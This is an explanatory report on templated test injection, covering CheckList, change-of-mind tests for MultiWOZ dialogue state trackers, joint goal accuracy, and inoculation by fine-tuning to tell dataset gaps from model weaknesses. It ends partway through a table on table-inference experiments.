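# Templated test injection: finding brittle models and deciding whether the model or its training data is at fault

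## What a templated test is and what it can reveal

A templated test is a test case that a program writes by filling the gaps in a fixed sentence pattern, the template. Researchers use such tests to check whether a trained language system can handle a situation missing from its usual test data. They can run the filled sentences on their own or inject them, which means inserting them into the examples of an existing dataset and leaving the rest unchanged. The method takes little work because one pattern yields hundreds of cases and nobody has to label the answers by hand. Researchers disagree about what a failure on such a test means.

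### Why an ordinary test set misses things

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes. Developers usually split their examples into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, and use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They don't use the test set until the end, when the model's score on it estimates how well the model will do on new examples.

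That estimate only holds for new examples of the same kind. Most benchmarks (public datasets on which researchers compare models) take all three parts from one collection, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests of this sort as the core of nearly all machine learning evaluation. A separate test set can show that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't reveal a gap in the whole collection. If no customer cancels in ten thousand recorded bookings, neither the training set nor the test set contains a cancellation, so a model that cannot cancel a booking can still get full marks.

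MultiWOZ, a standard benchmark for booking assistants, contains 10,438 typed conversations between crowd workers playing a tourist and a clerk. The conversations cover seven domains, such as hotels, trains and taxis. In *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) randomly set aside 1,000 conversations for validation and 1,000 for testing.

The training and test sets are very alike. *CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) found that the training set covers 99.5% of the taxi destinations in the test set. The two sets also combine details in similar ways. When users gave the size of their party, the type of food made up only 2.1% of the accompanying details in the training set and 1.6% in the test set, so an ordinary request for a Chinese restaurant for eight people is rare in both. When Li and colleagues generated new user messages with less familiar values and combinations, one leading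 system's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 18.6%. Paraphrasing the original messages lowered the systems' accuracy by at most about two points.

Changes of mind are a similar gap. MultiWOZ contains some changes of goal, because Budzianowski and colleagues sometimes told users to ask for things that were not in the database, and gave them an alternative to request once the clerk had told them so. *Oh My Mistake!* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different case, in which the user makes a decision, moves on, and later reverses it.

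### Dialogue state tracking and its score

A booking assistant needs an up-to-date record of what the user wants. Keeping that record during a conversation is called dialogue state tracking, and the model that does it is called a tracker. The record consists of slots, which are fields such as taxi destination or hotel price range. Each slot holds a value once the user has supplied one, and the record accumulates everything the user has asked for so far. Experiments on the MultiWOZ dataset commonly use 30 slots.

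One MultiWOZ conversation, which Kim and colleagues reproduce, has four turns and concerns a taxi:

| Turn | The user's message | Correct record after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a taxi from La Raza | departure: la raza |
| 2 | Wants to leave after 11:45 | departure: la raza; leave at: 11:45 |
| 3 | Is going to Restaurant 17 | departure: la raza; leave at: 11:45; destination: restaurant 17 |
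| 4 | Needs nothing else | no change |

The usual score for a tracker is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot in the predicted record is right. It is still in use, for example in *ESAinsTOD* (2026), a recent framework for training booking assistants. If $B_t$ is the correct record after turn $t$, $\hat{B}_t$ is the tracker's version, and the conversation has $T$ turns, then

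$$\text{JGA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{B}_t = B_t]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two records match exactly and as 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit within a turn.

Suppose the tracker writes 11:15 instead of 11:45 at turn 2, never corrects it, and gets everything else right. The record is correct after turn 1 and wrong after turns 2, 3 and 4, so joint goal accuracy is 1/4, or 25%. If the same error had come at turn 4, the score would have been 75%.

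That seems harsh for one wrong digit. An obvious alternative, slot accuracy, marks each slot separately. With 30 slots, 29 are right at each of the three bad turns (the empty ones count as right), and the conversation scores 97.5%. But Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022) point out in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* that a tracker that predicts nothing gets about 81% on this measure. In a real six-turn conversation they analyze, a tracker missed two details of a hotel at the third turn, and its joint goal accuracy was 33.33%, against a slot accuracy of 94.44%. Joint goal accuracy has remained the main measure.

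This harshness matters especially for injection. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reports that one tracker's final record was wrong in 642 of 999 MultiWOZ test conversations, mostly because of a mistake near the start. If a researcher adds a new turn to the end of one of those 642 conversations, the record is already wrong, so the tracker will almost always score zero on the new turn, however well it handles the new request.

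Many current systems keep no such record. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026), which still uses MultiWOZ, explains that general-purpose language models can act directly on the conversation history. The requests have also changed. Classic trackers fill a fixed list of slots, while *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) deals with open-ended instructions about a response, such as a word limit, which users add, change and withdraw.

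### Filling a template and inserting the result

Kim and colleagues wrote templates for a user who changes an earlier request. One of them reads "Wait, it might be better to change {domain} {slot} to {value}." To make a test case from the taxi conversation, a program does the following:

1. It copies the last turn together with its correct record.
2. It picks one filled slot at random, say the leaving time, which stands at 11:45.
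3. It picks a different value for that slot from the dataset's list of possible values, say 15:00.
4. It writes 15:00 into the copied record.
5. It puts the same slot and value into the template, makes the result the user's new message, and gives the clerk a short filler line to go before it.

The conversation now has a fifth turn, in which the user writes "Wait, it might be better to change taxi leave at to 15:00." This is a change-of-mind turn, which Kim and colleagues call a "turnback". The correct record is now la raza, 15:00, restaurant 17. No one has to label this turn by hand, because the program edited the record first and built the sentence from the edit. If the tracker still gives 11:45, it has made an old-value error, which means it filled the right slot with a value that the user has since replaced.

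Automatic answers are an advantage in a dataset like MultiWOZ, where the human labels contain mistakes. In the hotel conversation from Dey and colleagues, for example, the user agrees to visit a suggested church, but the official record leaves it out. An automatic answer is guaranteed to be correct only for the edited slot, because the program copies the rest of the record from the original, including any errors.

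The sentences are stiff, and no customer talks about changing "taxi leave at". Kim and colleagues accepted this on purpose, since a message that spells out the domain, the slot and the new value should be the easiest version of the task.

The same method works without a fixed list of slots. Varshney and Yadav script a conversation as a series of edits, in which the user adds one instruction, amends another and revokes a third. A program then uses the edits to list exactly which instructions are in force after each turn, and keeps a second list of those that no longer apply.

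### CheckList, the general form

Templated tests can also be used outside conversations. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a general method around them called CheckList. It borrows the software engineering practice of testing a program by its inputs and outputs, without looking inside. The tester draws up a grid with capabilities as rows (such as handling negation, names and the order of events) and types of test as columns, then tries to fill each cell with tests.

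A template produces many test sentences from one pattern. In "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.", each gap has a list of values, and the program generates every combination. Two negations, two verbs and three things give twelve sentences, such as "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service".

CheckList has three types of test, which are easiest to see in sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the failure rates given here on Google's commercial model in late 2019.

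A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple examples with known answers. For example, the model should label "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral, but it got 54.2% of such sentences wrong. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline. Swapping locations changed the model's predicted sentiment in 20.8% of cases. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases.

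Invariance and directional tests need no labels on the original text because they only compare the model's answers before and after the change. A test that injects a change of mind combines both. The model's answer for the leaving time must change to exactly 15:00, and its answers for the departure point and destination must stay the same.

Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with some experience in the field two hours to test a model that judges whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. They split the participants into three equal groups to find out whether the list of capabilities and the template tools help. One group worked unaided, one received the list, and one received both. All participants wrote only minimum functionality tests.

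| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People given both the list of capabilities and templates found almost three times as many bugs as those given neither, but most of that gain came with the list. Adding templates raised the average from 5.5 to 6.2 bugs, a difference smaller than the margin Ribeiro and colleagues report for either figure. With groups of six, the study provides little evidence of how much templates add to the number of bugs found. Templates clearly did multiply the number of test cases, which helps when a model handles some forms of negation but not others. The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but another rater's totals were nearly identical.

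The method also helped the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model find many bugs they had not known about, even though they had already tested the model heavily. In a session of about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 tests and ran about 20 of them.

Passing a templated test proves less than failing one. When commercial models passed some simple fairness checks, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the models were not unfair enough to fail them. A model that fails a templated test may still handle most real sentences of the same kind. BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained further on film reviews, was right on 91.5% of the real review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of templated sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." RoBERTa, a related model with the same further training, failed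 7.2% of the templated sentences.

### Retraining, and the three suspects

Researchers can use targeted retraining to find out why a model failed. They generate new examples of the scenario, train the model on them, and test it again on examples it has not seen. The retest should use held-out templates, meaning sentence patterns that were absent from training, since a model could otherwise succeed by learning one particular sentence. Kim and colleagues wrote three templates for training, three others for validation and three more for testing. Researchers should also rerun the original test set, in case the retraining has made the model worse at what it could do before. Retraining aims to close the performance gap, which is the model's score on the original test set minus its score on the challenge set (a test set that targets one suspected weakness). A model that scores 80% on the original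 set and 50% on the challenge set has a gap of 30 points, and retraining that raises the 50% to 74% closes four fifths of it. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) uses a small amount of such retraining to diagnose the cause of a failure.

A model can fail a templated test because of its training data, the model itself or the test. Liu and colleagues call it a dataset weakness when the original data has a gap, and a model weakness when a whole family of models cannot handle some feature of language. They note that both can be present at once, and that some failures reflect the challenge set more than either weakness.

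In the taxi conversation, the tracker answers 11:45 after the user has asked for 15:00. It may have been capable of learning to replace a settled value, but its training data contained no examples of users changing one. Something in its design may instead make it keep the old time, even after training on thousands of such examples. Or the template's odd wording may be the only problem, and the tracker would have handled the change if a customer had written "actually, make it three o'clock".

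## The change-of-mind experiment and its result

Kim and colleagues released the first version of *Oh My Mistake!* in 2021 and published the final one at a workshop on dialogue systems in December 2022. They wanted to know whether standard benchmark conversations are varied enough to prepare a tracker for a user who reverses an earlier decision, and they expected the answer to be no. According to them, nobody in MultiWOZ takes back a choice, so training on it gives a tracker no examples of replacing a settled value.

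### Four scenarios

Kim and colleagues defined four change-of-mind scenarios. In the single scenario, the user changes one slot once. In the return scenario, the user changes a slot and then changes it back. In the dual-value scenario, the user changes the same slot twice, to two different new values. In the dual-slot scenario, the user changes one slot and then another. The single scenario adds one turn to a conversation and each of the others adds two, a difference that affects the scores considerably.

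The program always starts from the last turn of a conversation, because that turn's record holds everything the user has asked for. It builds the first new turn with the copying and editing procedure described earlier, and any second one by running the procedure again on the first. It skips conversations in which the user never filled a slot, and the dual-slot scenario needs more than one filled slot.

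For each new turn, the program randomly picks one of the three templates for that phase of the experiment. A training conversation might end with "Umm. I think it's better to change {domain} {slot} to {value}." and a test conversation might end with a turn that opens "Hold on, I've been thinking about it". The templates open differently in the two phases but use nearly the same words around the placeholders.

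The dataset was MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected edition with 8,420 conversations for training, 1,000 for validation and 999 for testing.

### The trackers and the drop in their scores

Kim and colleagues tested three trackers with different designs. TRADE processes the whole conversation so far with a recurrent network, an older type of neural network that takes in text word by word. At every turn it generates values for all 30 slots from scratch, and it can copy words from the conversation. SUMBT uses BERT to compare the conversation with every value on a fixed list, and picks the closest one for each slot.

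Transformer-DST carries its previous record forward instead. It builds on SOM-DST, a tracker that Kim, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory*. (This is a different Kim, at the Korean company Naver.) At each turn, the model reads the previous turn, the current turn and its own previous record. For each slot, it then chooses whether to keep the value, delete it, note that the user doesn't care, or update it. It writes new text only for the slots it has chosen to update.

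A fourth model in the experiment was a copy of TRADE that was also trained on conversations from CoCo, Li and colleagues' generator of unfamiliar requests.

Kim and colleagues first trained everything on the ordinary data and injected changes of mind only into the test set. The joint goal accuracies were as follows, in percent:

| Tracker | Original test | Single | Return | Dual value | Dual slot |
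|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 49.55 | 44.05 | 42.13 | 39.76 | 39.40 |
| TRADE with CoCo | 50.21 | 44.49 | 42.80 | 39.95 | 39.80 |
| SUMBT | 46.99 | 42.72 | 40.41 | 39.29 | 38.63 |
| Transformer-DST | 54.47 | 49.84 | 47.74 | 46.00 | 44.98 |

Every tracker lost between 4 and 6 points in the single scenario and between 8 and 11 in the dual-slot scenario. The CoCo conversations did not help. TRADE lost 5.50 points in the single scenario without them and 5.72 with them. Kim and colleagues interpret the pattern across the columns to mean that more complicated changes cause larger losses.

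Real customers may cause larger losses than these, since they can express a change less directly than the templates do.

### One taxi booking, changed four ways

Kim and colleagues print a tracker's answers for the taxi conversation from La Raza to Restaurant 17 under each scenario. Before the injected turns, the tracker's record was right in every case. This is what happened afterwards, without any retraining:

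| Scenario | First new turn | Tracker's answer | Second new turn | Tracker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | departure becomes London Liverpool Street | still La Raza | none | |
| Return | departure becomes The Copper Kettle | still La Raza | departure goes back to La Raza | La Raza |
| Dual value | leaving time becomes 10:15 | 10:15 | leaving time becomes 12:00 | still 10:15 |
| Dual slot | leaving time becomes 15:00 | still 11:45 | destination becomes Finches Bed and Breakfast | new destination, but leaving time still 11:45 |

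In every mistake, the tracker kept the old value. After training on the matching scenario, it got every new turn right. These examples are hand-picked from one conversation, but they show the error clearly. They also show that the tracker didn't always make it, since it accepted a change of leaving time to 10:15 in one version of the conversation and missed a change to 15:00 in another.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *MoNET*, call this kind of error "state momentum". They found that trackers which take their previous record as input tend to keep its values, even when the user has changed one or the tracker had it wrong. That is consistent with Transformer-DST's result, but it can't fully explain the errors, because TRADE doesn't take a previous record as input and lost more points than Transformer-DST in all four scenarios.

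Joint goal accuracy gives odd scores in two of these examples. In the return scenario, the tracker missed both changes, yet the second new turn counts as correct because the user had returned to the old value. In the dual-slot scenario, the tracker missed the new leaving time but caught the new destination. Both new turns count as wrong, because the old leaving time was still in the record when the destination changed.

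### Retraining with injected turns

Kim and colleagues then added changes of mind to the training and validation conversations as well. Every tracker improved in every scenario. When every training conversation had an injected change, the average gain was 1.83 points in the single scenario and 4.90 in the dual-slot scenario. The average losses had been about 5.0 and 9.6 points, so retraining recovered a little over a third of the loss in the single scenario and about half in the dual-slot scenario.

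They also varied the share of conversations with an injected change, separately for training and testing. These are the results for Transformer-DST in the single scenario:

| Test conversations injected | No retraining | 30% of training conversations | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.47 | 54.40 | 54.32 | 54.44 | 52.80 |
| 30% | 53.04 | 53.81 | 53.84 | 54.00 | 52.22 |
| 50% | 52.06 | 53.44 | 53.36 | 53.46 | 51.88 |
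| 70% | 50.90 | 52.81 | 52.78 | 52.73 | 51.12 |
| 100% | 49.84 | 51.98 | 52.23 | 52.32 | 50.65 |

Without retraining, the tracker's score falls steadily as more of the test conversations contain a change. Injecting a change into 70% of the training conversations raises the score on the fully injected test from 49.84% to 52.32%, the best result on that test, and barely lowers the score on the original test. The gap between the two tests shrinks from 4.63 points to 2.12. Injecting a change into every training conversation works much less well, gaining only 0.81 points on the fully injected test and losing 1.67 on the original.

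The right dose varied between trackers:

| Tracker | Best dose for the fully injected test | Fully injected test, before and after | Original test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 100% | 44.05 → 46.36 | 49.55 → 48.81 |
| TRADE with CoCo | 50% | 44.49 → 46.73 | 50.21 → 49.80 |
| SUMBT | 100% | 42.72 → 46.04 | 46.99 → 47.10 |
| Transformer-DST | 70% | 49.84 → 52.32 | 54.47 → 54.44 |

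Kim and colleagues picked these best doses by looking at the test scores, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. The tables also give a single score per cell, with no margin of error. *Slot Self-Attentive Dialogue State Tracking* (2021), which introduced a tracker called STAR, reports a standard deviation of 0.34 points between STAR runs on the same dataset. If Transformer-DST varies about as much, the differences between its 30%, 50% and 70% columns mean little, but the gain from retraining is too large to be noise.

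The trackers recovered even though their design stayed the same and only the data changed, so Kim and colleagues concluded that the original data must have held the trackers back. In the abstract, they write without qualification that "the problem is not with the DST models" (DST is dialogue state tracking) but with the construction of the benchmark. In the conclusion of the published version, they make the milder claim that building the right benchmark matters as much as improving the models.

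In the published scores, retraining closed about half of Transformer-DST's gap. A sceptic could argue that the tracker should have recovered fully if missing data were its only problem. Whether that objection holds depends on what makes up the remaining gap, which is hard to tell from joint goal accuracy.

### How many injected turns the trackers got right

The fall from 54.47% to 49.84% looks modest because it is averaged over all the turns in the test set, most of which are original turns that the injection leaves untouched. The relevant number is the share of injected turns that the tracker got right. Kim and colleagues don't give it, so the estimates below are this report's own, calculated from their scores.

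Let $N$ be the number of original turns and $M$ the number of injected ones, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the scores without and with injection. The tracker was right on $A_0N$ turns of the original test and on $A_1(N+M)$ turns of the injected test. A tracker works forward through a conversation, so a new turn at the end can't alter its answers to earlier turns. The difference between the two counts must therefore come from the injected turns, and the share of those it got right is

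$$p = \frac{A_1(N+M) - A_0N}{M}$$

In their later paper on the mismatch between dialogue and metric, Kim and colleagues count 7,368 turns in the 999 test conversations, as do Dey and colleagues. The single scenario injects at most one turn per conversation, so $M$ is at most 999 and the total is at most 8,367 turns. For Transformer-DST before retraining, $0.4984 \times 8{,}367$ is about 4,170 correct turns, and $0.5447 \times 7{,}368$ is about 4,013. That leaves about 157 correct answers on 999 injected turns, or about 16%.

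Here is the same calculation for every tracker, using the best retraining dose from the previous table. The first column of figures is the score each tracker would have if it got every injected turn wrong.

| Tracker | Score with every injected turn wrong | Actual score | Injected turns right before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 43.6 | 44.05 | 3.5% | 28% |
| TRADE with CoCo | 44.2 | 44.49 | 2.3% | 24% |
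| SUMBT | 41.4 | 42.72 | 11% | 38% |
| Transformer-DST | 48.0 | 49.84 | 16% | 37% |

Injected turns make up just under 12% of the enlarged test set, so failing all of them would have lowered Transformer-DST's score by only 6.5 points. TRADE's score fell from 49.55% to 44.05%, within half a point of where total failure on the injected turns would have put it. It got about 96% of those turns wrong, which would be hard to guess from the drop in its overall score.

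The estimates are rough but fairly stable. If the program skipped some conversations and $M$ was really 950, the figures for Transformer-DST would be 14% before retraining and 36% after it. The test sets with changes in 30%, 50% and 70% of conversations give figures for the same model of between 13% and 18% before retraining and between 35% and 43% after it.

The recovery now looks much bigger. TRADE went from 35 correct injected turns to about 280, which raised the headline score by 2.31 points.

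The estimates also show a difference between the trackers that isn't visible in the headline losses. SUMBT does worse than TRADE on the original test, but before retraining it got about three times as many injected turns right. Both were trained on MultiWOZ, which has few examples of users changing their minds. That gap in the data may explain why both trackers did badly, but it doesn't explain why TRADE did so much worse than SUMBT. The trackers' design is an obvious possible cause.

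### Are the complicated scenarios harder?

The same formula works for the other three scenarios, with up to 1,998 injected turns instead of 999. It gives these shares of injected turns right before retraining:

| Tracker | Single | Return | Dual value | Dual slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 3.5% | 14.8% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| TRADE with CoCo | 2.3% | 15.5% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| SUMBT | 11.2% | 16.1% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
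| Transformer-DST | 15.7% | 22.9% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

Changing a slot twice was hardly harder per turn for the trackers than changing it once. The loss in the dual-value scenario was nearly double that in the single scenario because the program had added twice as many turns that the trackers mostly got wrong. This undercuts the claim that more complicated changes do more damage, at least for this scenario.

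The return scenario was the easiest by this count because, as the taxi example shows, a tracker that misses both changes still gets the second turn right if its record was right beforehand.

Only the dual-slot scenario looks harder than the single one. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since missing the first change makes the second turn wrong as well. Another part may be an artefact of the estimate, because fewer conversations have the two filled slots this scenario needs, so the true $M$ is below 1,998.

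### Why the ceiling is far below 100%

After retraining, Transformer-DST still got only 37% of the injected turns right. It may have caught most changes of mind, though, since an injected turn also counts as wrong if there is an old mistake elsewhere in the record.

In the mismatch paper by Kim and colleagues, the tracker SOM-DST had a wrong final record in 642 of the 999 test conversations, or about 64%. Only 59 of those 642 had a correct record at any turn after the first error, sometimes by luck. In one, a user asked for a "nice restaurant" and the tracker recorded a preference for expensive ones. Two turns later the user happened to ask for somewhere expensive, which made the record correct until the tracker's next mistake.

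Two other experiments confirm that earlier errors account for much of the lost accuracy. Kim, Yang and colleagues gave SOM-DST the correct previous record at every turn instead of its own, and its joint goal accuracy rose from 53.01% to 81.00%. *Slot Self-Attentive Dialogue State Tracking* measures STAR's accuracy at each turn. It fell as conversations went on, but stayed fairly steady when STAR received the correct previous record. The injected turns come at the end of the conversation, where a tracker working from its own record is least accurate.

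If Transformer-DST's final records were about as good as SOM-DST's, its practical ceiling on the injected turns was about 36%. Its score of 37% after retraining would then mean that it handled nearly every change it could reasonably be expected to handle, up from a bit under half of them before retraining, when it scored 16%.

The ceiling is approximate. Transformer-DST is a slightly better tracker than SOM-DST, so its final records were probably right somewhat more often. An injected change can also correct an earlier error. If the only mistake in the record is a leaving time of 11:15 instead of 11:45, and the user now asks for 15:00, a tracker that follows the request ends up with a perfect record. *Oh My Mistake!* doesn't report accuracy at the last original turn for any of its trackers, before or after retraining, so readers can't tell how complete the recovery was.

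The same problem affects the original drop. If the program had appended a turn in which the user asks for nothing new, and Transformer-DST had kept its record unchanged, with 36% of its final records right, its score would still have fallen from 54.47% to about 52.2%. On those assumptions, adding any turn at the end accounts for nearly half of the 4.63-point drop. The retrained tracker scored 52.32%, almost exactly what the harmless turn would have produced.

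This answers the sceptic's point about the 2.12-point gap that remained after retraining. Nearly all of that gap could easily be old errors counted again rather than missed changes. If so, the evidence that these trackers can learn to handle the templated changes is stronger than Kim and colleagues' own scores suggest, though this reading relies on a figure from a related tracker.

### Measures that would separate the two kinds of error

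Dey and colleagues offer a measure that comes close to what the experiment needed. They count a turn as locally correct if everything the user newly asked for is in the tracker's record, and everything the tracker newly added is in the correct record. With $B_t$ for the correct record after turn $t$ and $\hat{B}_t$ for the tracker's version, the two conditions are

$$B_t \setminus B_{t-1} \subseteq \hat{B}_t \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{B}_t \setminus \hat{B}_{t-1} \subseteq B_t$$

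where the backslash means "the entries in the first record that are not in the second". An old mistake in some other slot no longer counts against the tracker. By this measure SOM-DST got 6,084 of the 7,368 original turns right, compared with 3,912 by joint goal accuracy. So in 2,172 of its 3,456 failed turns, or 63%, the tracker had done nothing wrong at that turn. For TRADE the counts were 5,287 and 3,600, and 45% of its failed turns were of this kind.

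In the dual-slot taxi example, the measure would accurately mark the missed leaving time as wrong and the new destination as right. It would still give the tracker undeserved credit in the return scenario, where the tracker's old value happens to match the final request.

Other common measures would be worse. A tracker that ignores a change still scores 29 out of 30 on slot accuracy. Relative slot accuracy, which Kim and colleagues propose in the mismatch paper, leaves out slots that are empty in both records. The tracker would still score two thirds on the taxi booking, because the two slots the user didn't change are right.

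With a tracker like Transformer-DST, which reads its previous record, testers can also solve the problem directly by supplying the correct record just before the injected turn and seeing what the tracker does with the change. Another solution is to test only the altered item. Chen and Huang's 2025 paper *Exploring Conversational Adaptability* does this with a templated change-of-mind test for chatbots, built from a later edition of MultiWOZ. The test ends with a question about the one thing the user changed, and the scoring separates answers that give the new value from those that give the old one.

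## The case that the training data is at fault

Suppose a tracker is trained on ten thousand taxi bookings in which every customer gives one leaving time and never changes it. A rule that records the first time given fits those bookings as well as a rule that records the latest. A tracker that learns the first rule has therefore learned as well as it could from the data, but it will record the wrong time when a customer changes their mind.

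One argument for blaming the data is that a model isn't at fault for failing at something its training data didn't cover. Another is that if the same model copes once it is given a few examples of users changing their minds, it presumably had the capacity all along and lacked only the examples. Kim and colleagues blamed MultiWOZ based on the second argument.

### When a test is fair to the model

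Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) make the strictest version of the first argument in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They argue that unless the training data certainly supports the generalisation a test demands, nobody can be sure whether a failure comes from the model or from a gap in the data that no model could overcome.

They treat a task as a tree of small operations, each of which passes its result up to the next. If $f_a$ is the operation at point $a$ of the tree, a training set $D$ is fair when

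$$\text{for every } a \text{ and every possible input } i \text{ of } f_a,\ \text{some example in } D \text{ applies } f_a \text{ to } i$$

If the training examples include "not false", which is true, but never "not true", the model can't distinguish negation from an operation that always gives true. A fair training set doesn't have to contain every example, though. Geiger and colleagues give eight short logical statements, four of which are enough for training because they show every operator with every input it can receive. The other four make a test that is new to the model but possible to pass.

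For a tracker, the relevant operation is writing a new value into a slot, and its inputs include the slot's current contents. By this standard, the change-of-mind test is fair only if some training turns replace an existing value.

The standard may be too lenient on models. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) applies it to COGS, a benchmark of sentence interpretation, and finds that all three of the benchmark's tasks on new sentence structures are unfair. It also points out that Geiger and colleagues define full coverage as sufficient for fairness but then call it a minimal requirement, which would make it necessary. If full coverage is only sufficient, a model trained without it may still have enough information to generalise. A human clerk doesn't need a training example to know that the latest instruction counts, and one could expect a good tracker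 to start from the same assumption. Full coverage also doesn't guarantee success, since standard models failed on larger datasets that Geiger and colleagues had built to provide it.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues turned the second argument, about recovery, into a procedure. They named it after vaccination because it gives the model a small dose of what harms it.

1. Train a model on the original dataset, then score it on the original test set and the challenge set.
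2. Set aside a small number of challenge examples that are not in the challenge test.
3. Continue the model's training on those examples (fine-tuning) until its score on the original validation set has gone five rounds without improving.
4. Score the model again on both tests.
5. Repeat with different doses, up to 1,000 examples. Each smaller dose is a subset of the larger ones.

The stopping rule relies on the original validation set to avoid using up more challenge examples and to show whether the model is forgetting its original task.

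Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| | Challenge score | Original score | What they take it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | rises to about the original score | stays high | the original dataset lacked variety |
| Outcome 2 | doesn't change | doesn't change | the model has a fundamental weakness and can't adapt |
| Outcome 3 | may or may not rise | falls | the two datasets conflict, for example in their mix of labels |

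The argument depends on the dose being small. A model that recovers after 100 examples probably had most of what it needed already, whereas one that needs 100,000 may have learned the skill from scratch. Kim and colleagues' smallest dose was 30% of the training conversations, or about 2,500 examples, which is too large for their retraining to count as inoculation in this sense.

### Six challenge sets, three different results

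Five of the six challenge sets that Liu and colleagues examined test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The first outcome is called entailment and the last neutral. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) introduced these five sets, which were built automatically, as "stress tests". Liu and colleagues used them to test two neural networks of the time, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, which they had trained on a large benchmark called MultiNLI.

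| Stress test | What it contains | Suspected weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | relying on how many words the sentences share | Outcome 1 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | taking "not" as a sign of contradiction | Outcome 1 |
| Spelling errors | misspelled words, such as "ordets" | coping badly with noisy text | Outcome 2 |
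| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | coping badly with a long premise and a short hypothesis | Outcome 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | sentence pairs about quantities, such as pounds of cement | being unable to calculate | Outcome 3 |

With just 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, ESIM closed over 90% of the performance gap on word overlap and negation while keeping its high score on the original test. These two results are the best evidence for blaming the data, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught the model much about language. It more likely learned to ignore an irrelevant phrase at the end of a sentence.

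Spelling errors and length mismatch stayed hard. Liu and colleagues also tried a version of ESIM that reads words letter by letter, and it adapted to misspellings no better, so the weakness went beyond how the model represents single words. Length mismatch is weaker evidence because ESIM's score on that test was initially only 2.5% lower than on the original, which left little to recover. Still, it is odd that the models quickly learned to handle "and true is true" in the hypothesis but not five copies of it in the premise.

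On the numerical test, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the decomposable attention model with 750, but both got substantially worse at the original task. Liu and colleagues doubt that either model learned arithmetic, since a few crude rules are enough to do well on this test.

The sixth set, Adversarial SQuAD, tests reading comprehension. The original SQuAD benchmark consists of questions about passages from Wikipedia. In 2017, Jia and Liang added to the end of each passage a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In one passage, John Elway plays in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence gives the jersey number of a "Quarterback Jeff Dean" in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", which wouldn't fool a careful human reader.

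After fine-tuning on 400 such examples, the BiDAF model closed just over 60% of the gap, but its score on the original SQuAD dropped by 7%. QANet showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues classed this as Outcome 3 and suspected that the models had learned a shortcut, since the distracting sentence always comes last.

Each of the three outcomes occurred in two of the six challenge sets, so only two sets clearly point to the data. The recoveries may also be slightly overstated, because Liu and colleagues reported the training setting with the best challenge score for each dose. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in inference models, describes the method as attributing failures either to missing training examples or to a model's inherent inability. It leaves out the third outcome, which is the hardest to interpret.

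### How later researchers used the method

In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) report that further training restored the accuracy of ELECTRA, a small language model, on altered examples from another inference benchmark, SNLI. ELECTRA had been right on 90.2% of entailment pairs, but putting a single misleading word, such as "nobody", in front of the hypothesis cut that to 25.8%. Verma and Agarwal then trained it on 6,000 more examples, half of them with such words. Its accuracy on the altered pairs rose to 90.1%, and it lost less than two points on any type of original pair.

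Here the training data contained a misleading pattern as well as a gap. In SNLI, 96% of the examples that contain "nobody" are contradictions, so the model had learned a pattern that holds in the benchmark but not in English in general.

In other cases the same procedure suggested that the model was at fault. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested a version of RoBERTa on inference from tables, using Wikipedia fact boxes as premises. They edited some hypotheses, for instance by changing an album's length from 46 minutes to 56, and some tables, for instance by giving the album the 125-minute running time of a film. Then they inoculated the model with 100, 200 or 300 examples of one kind or the other.

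| Inoculation with 100 examples | Altered cases with the opposite answer, before and after | Ordinary test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
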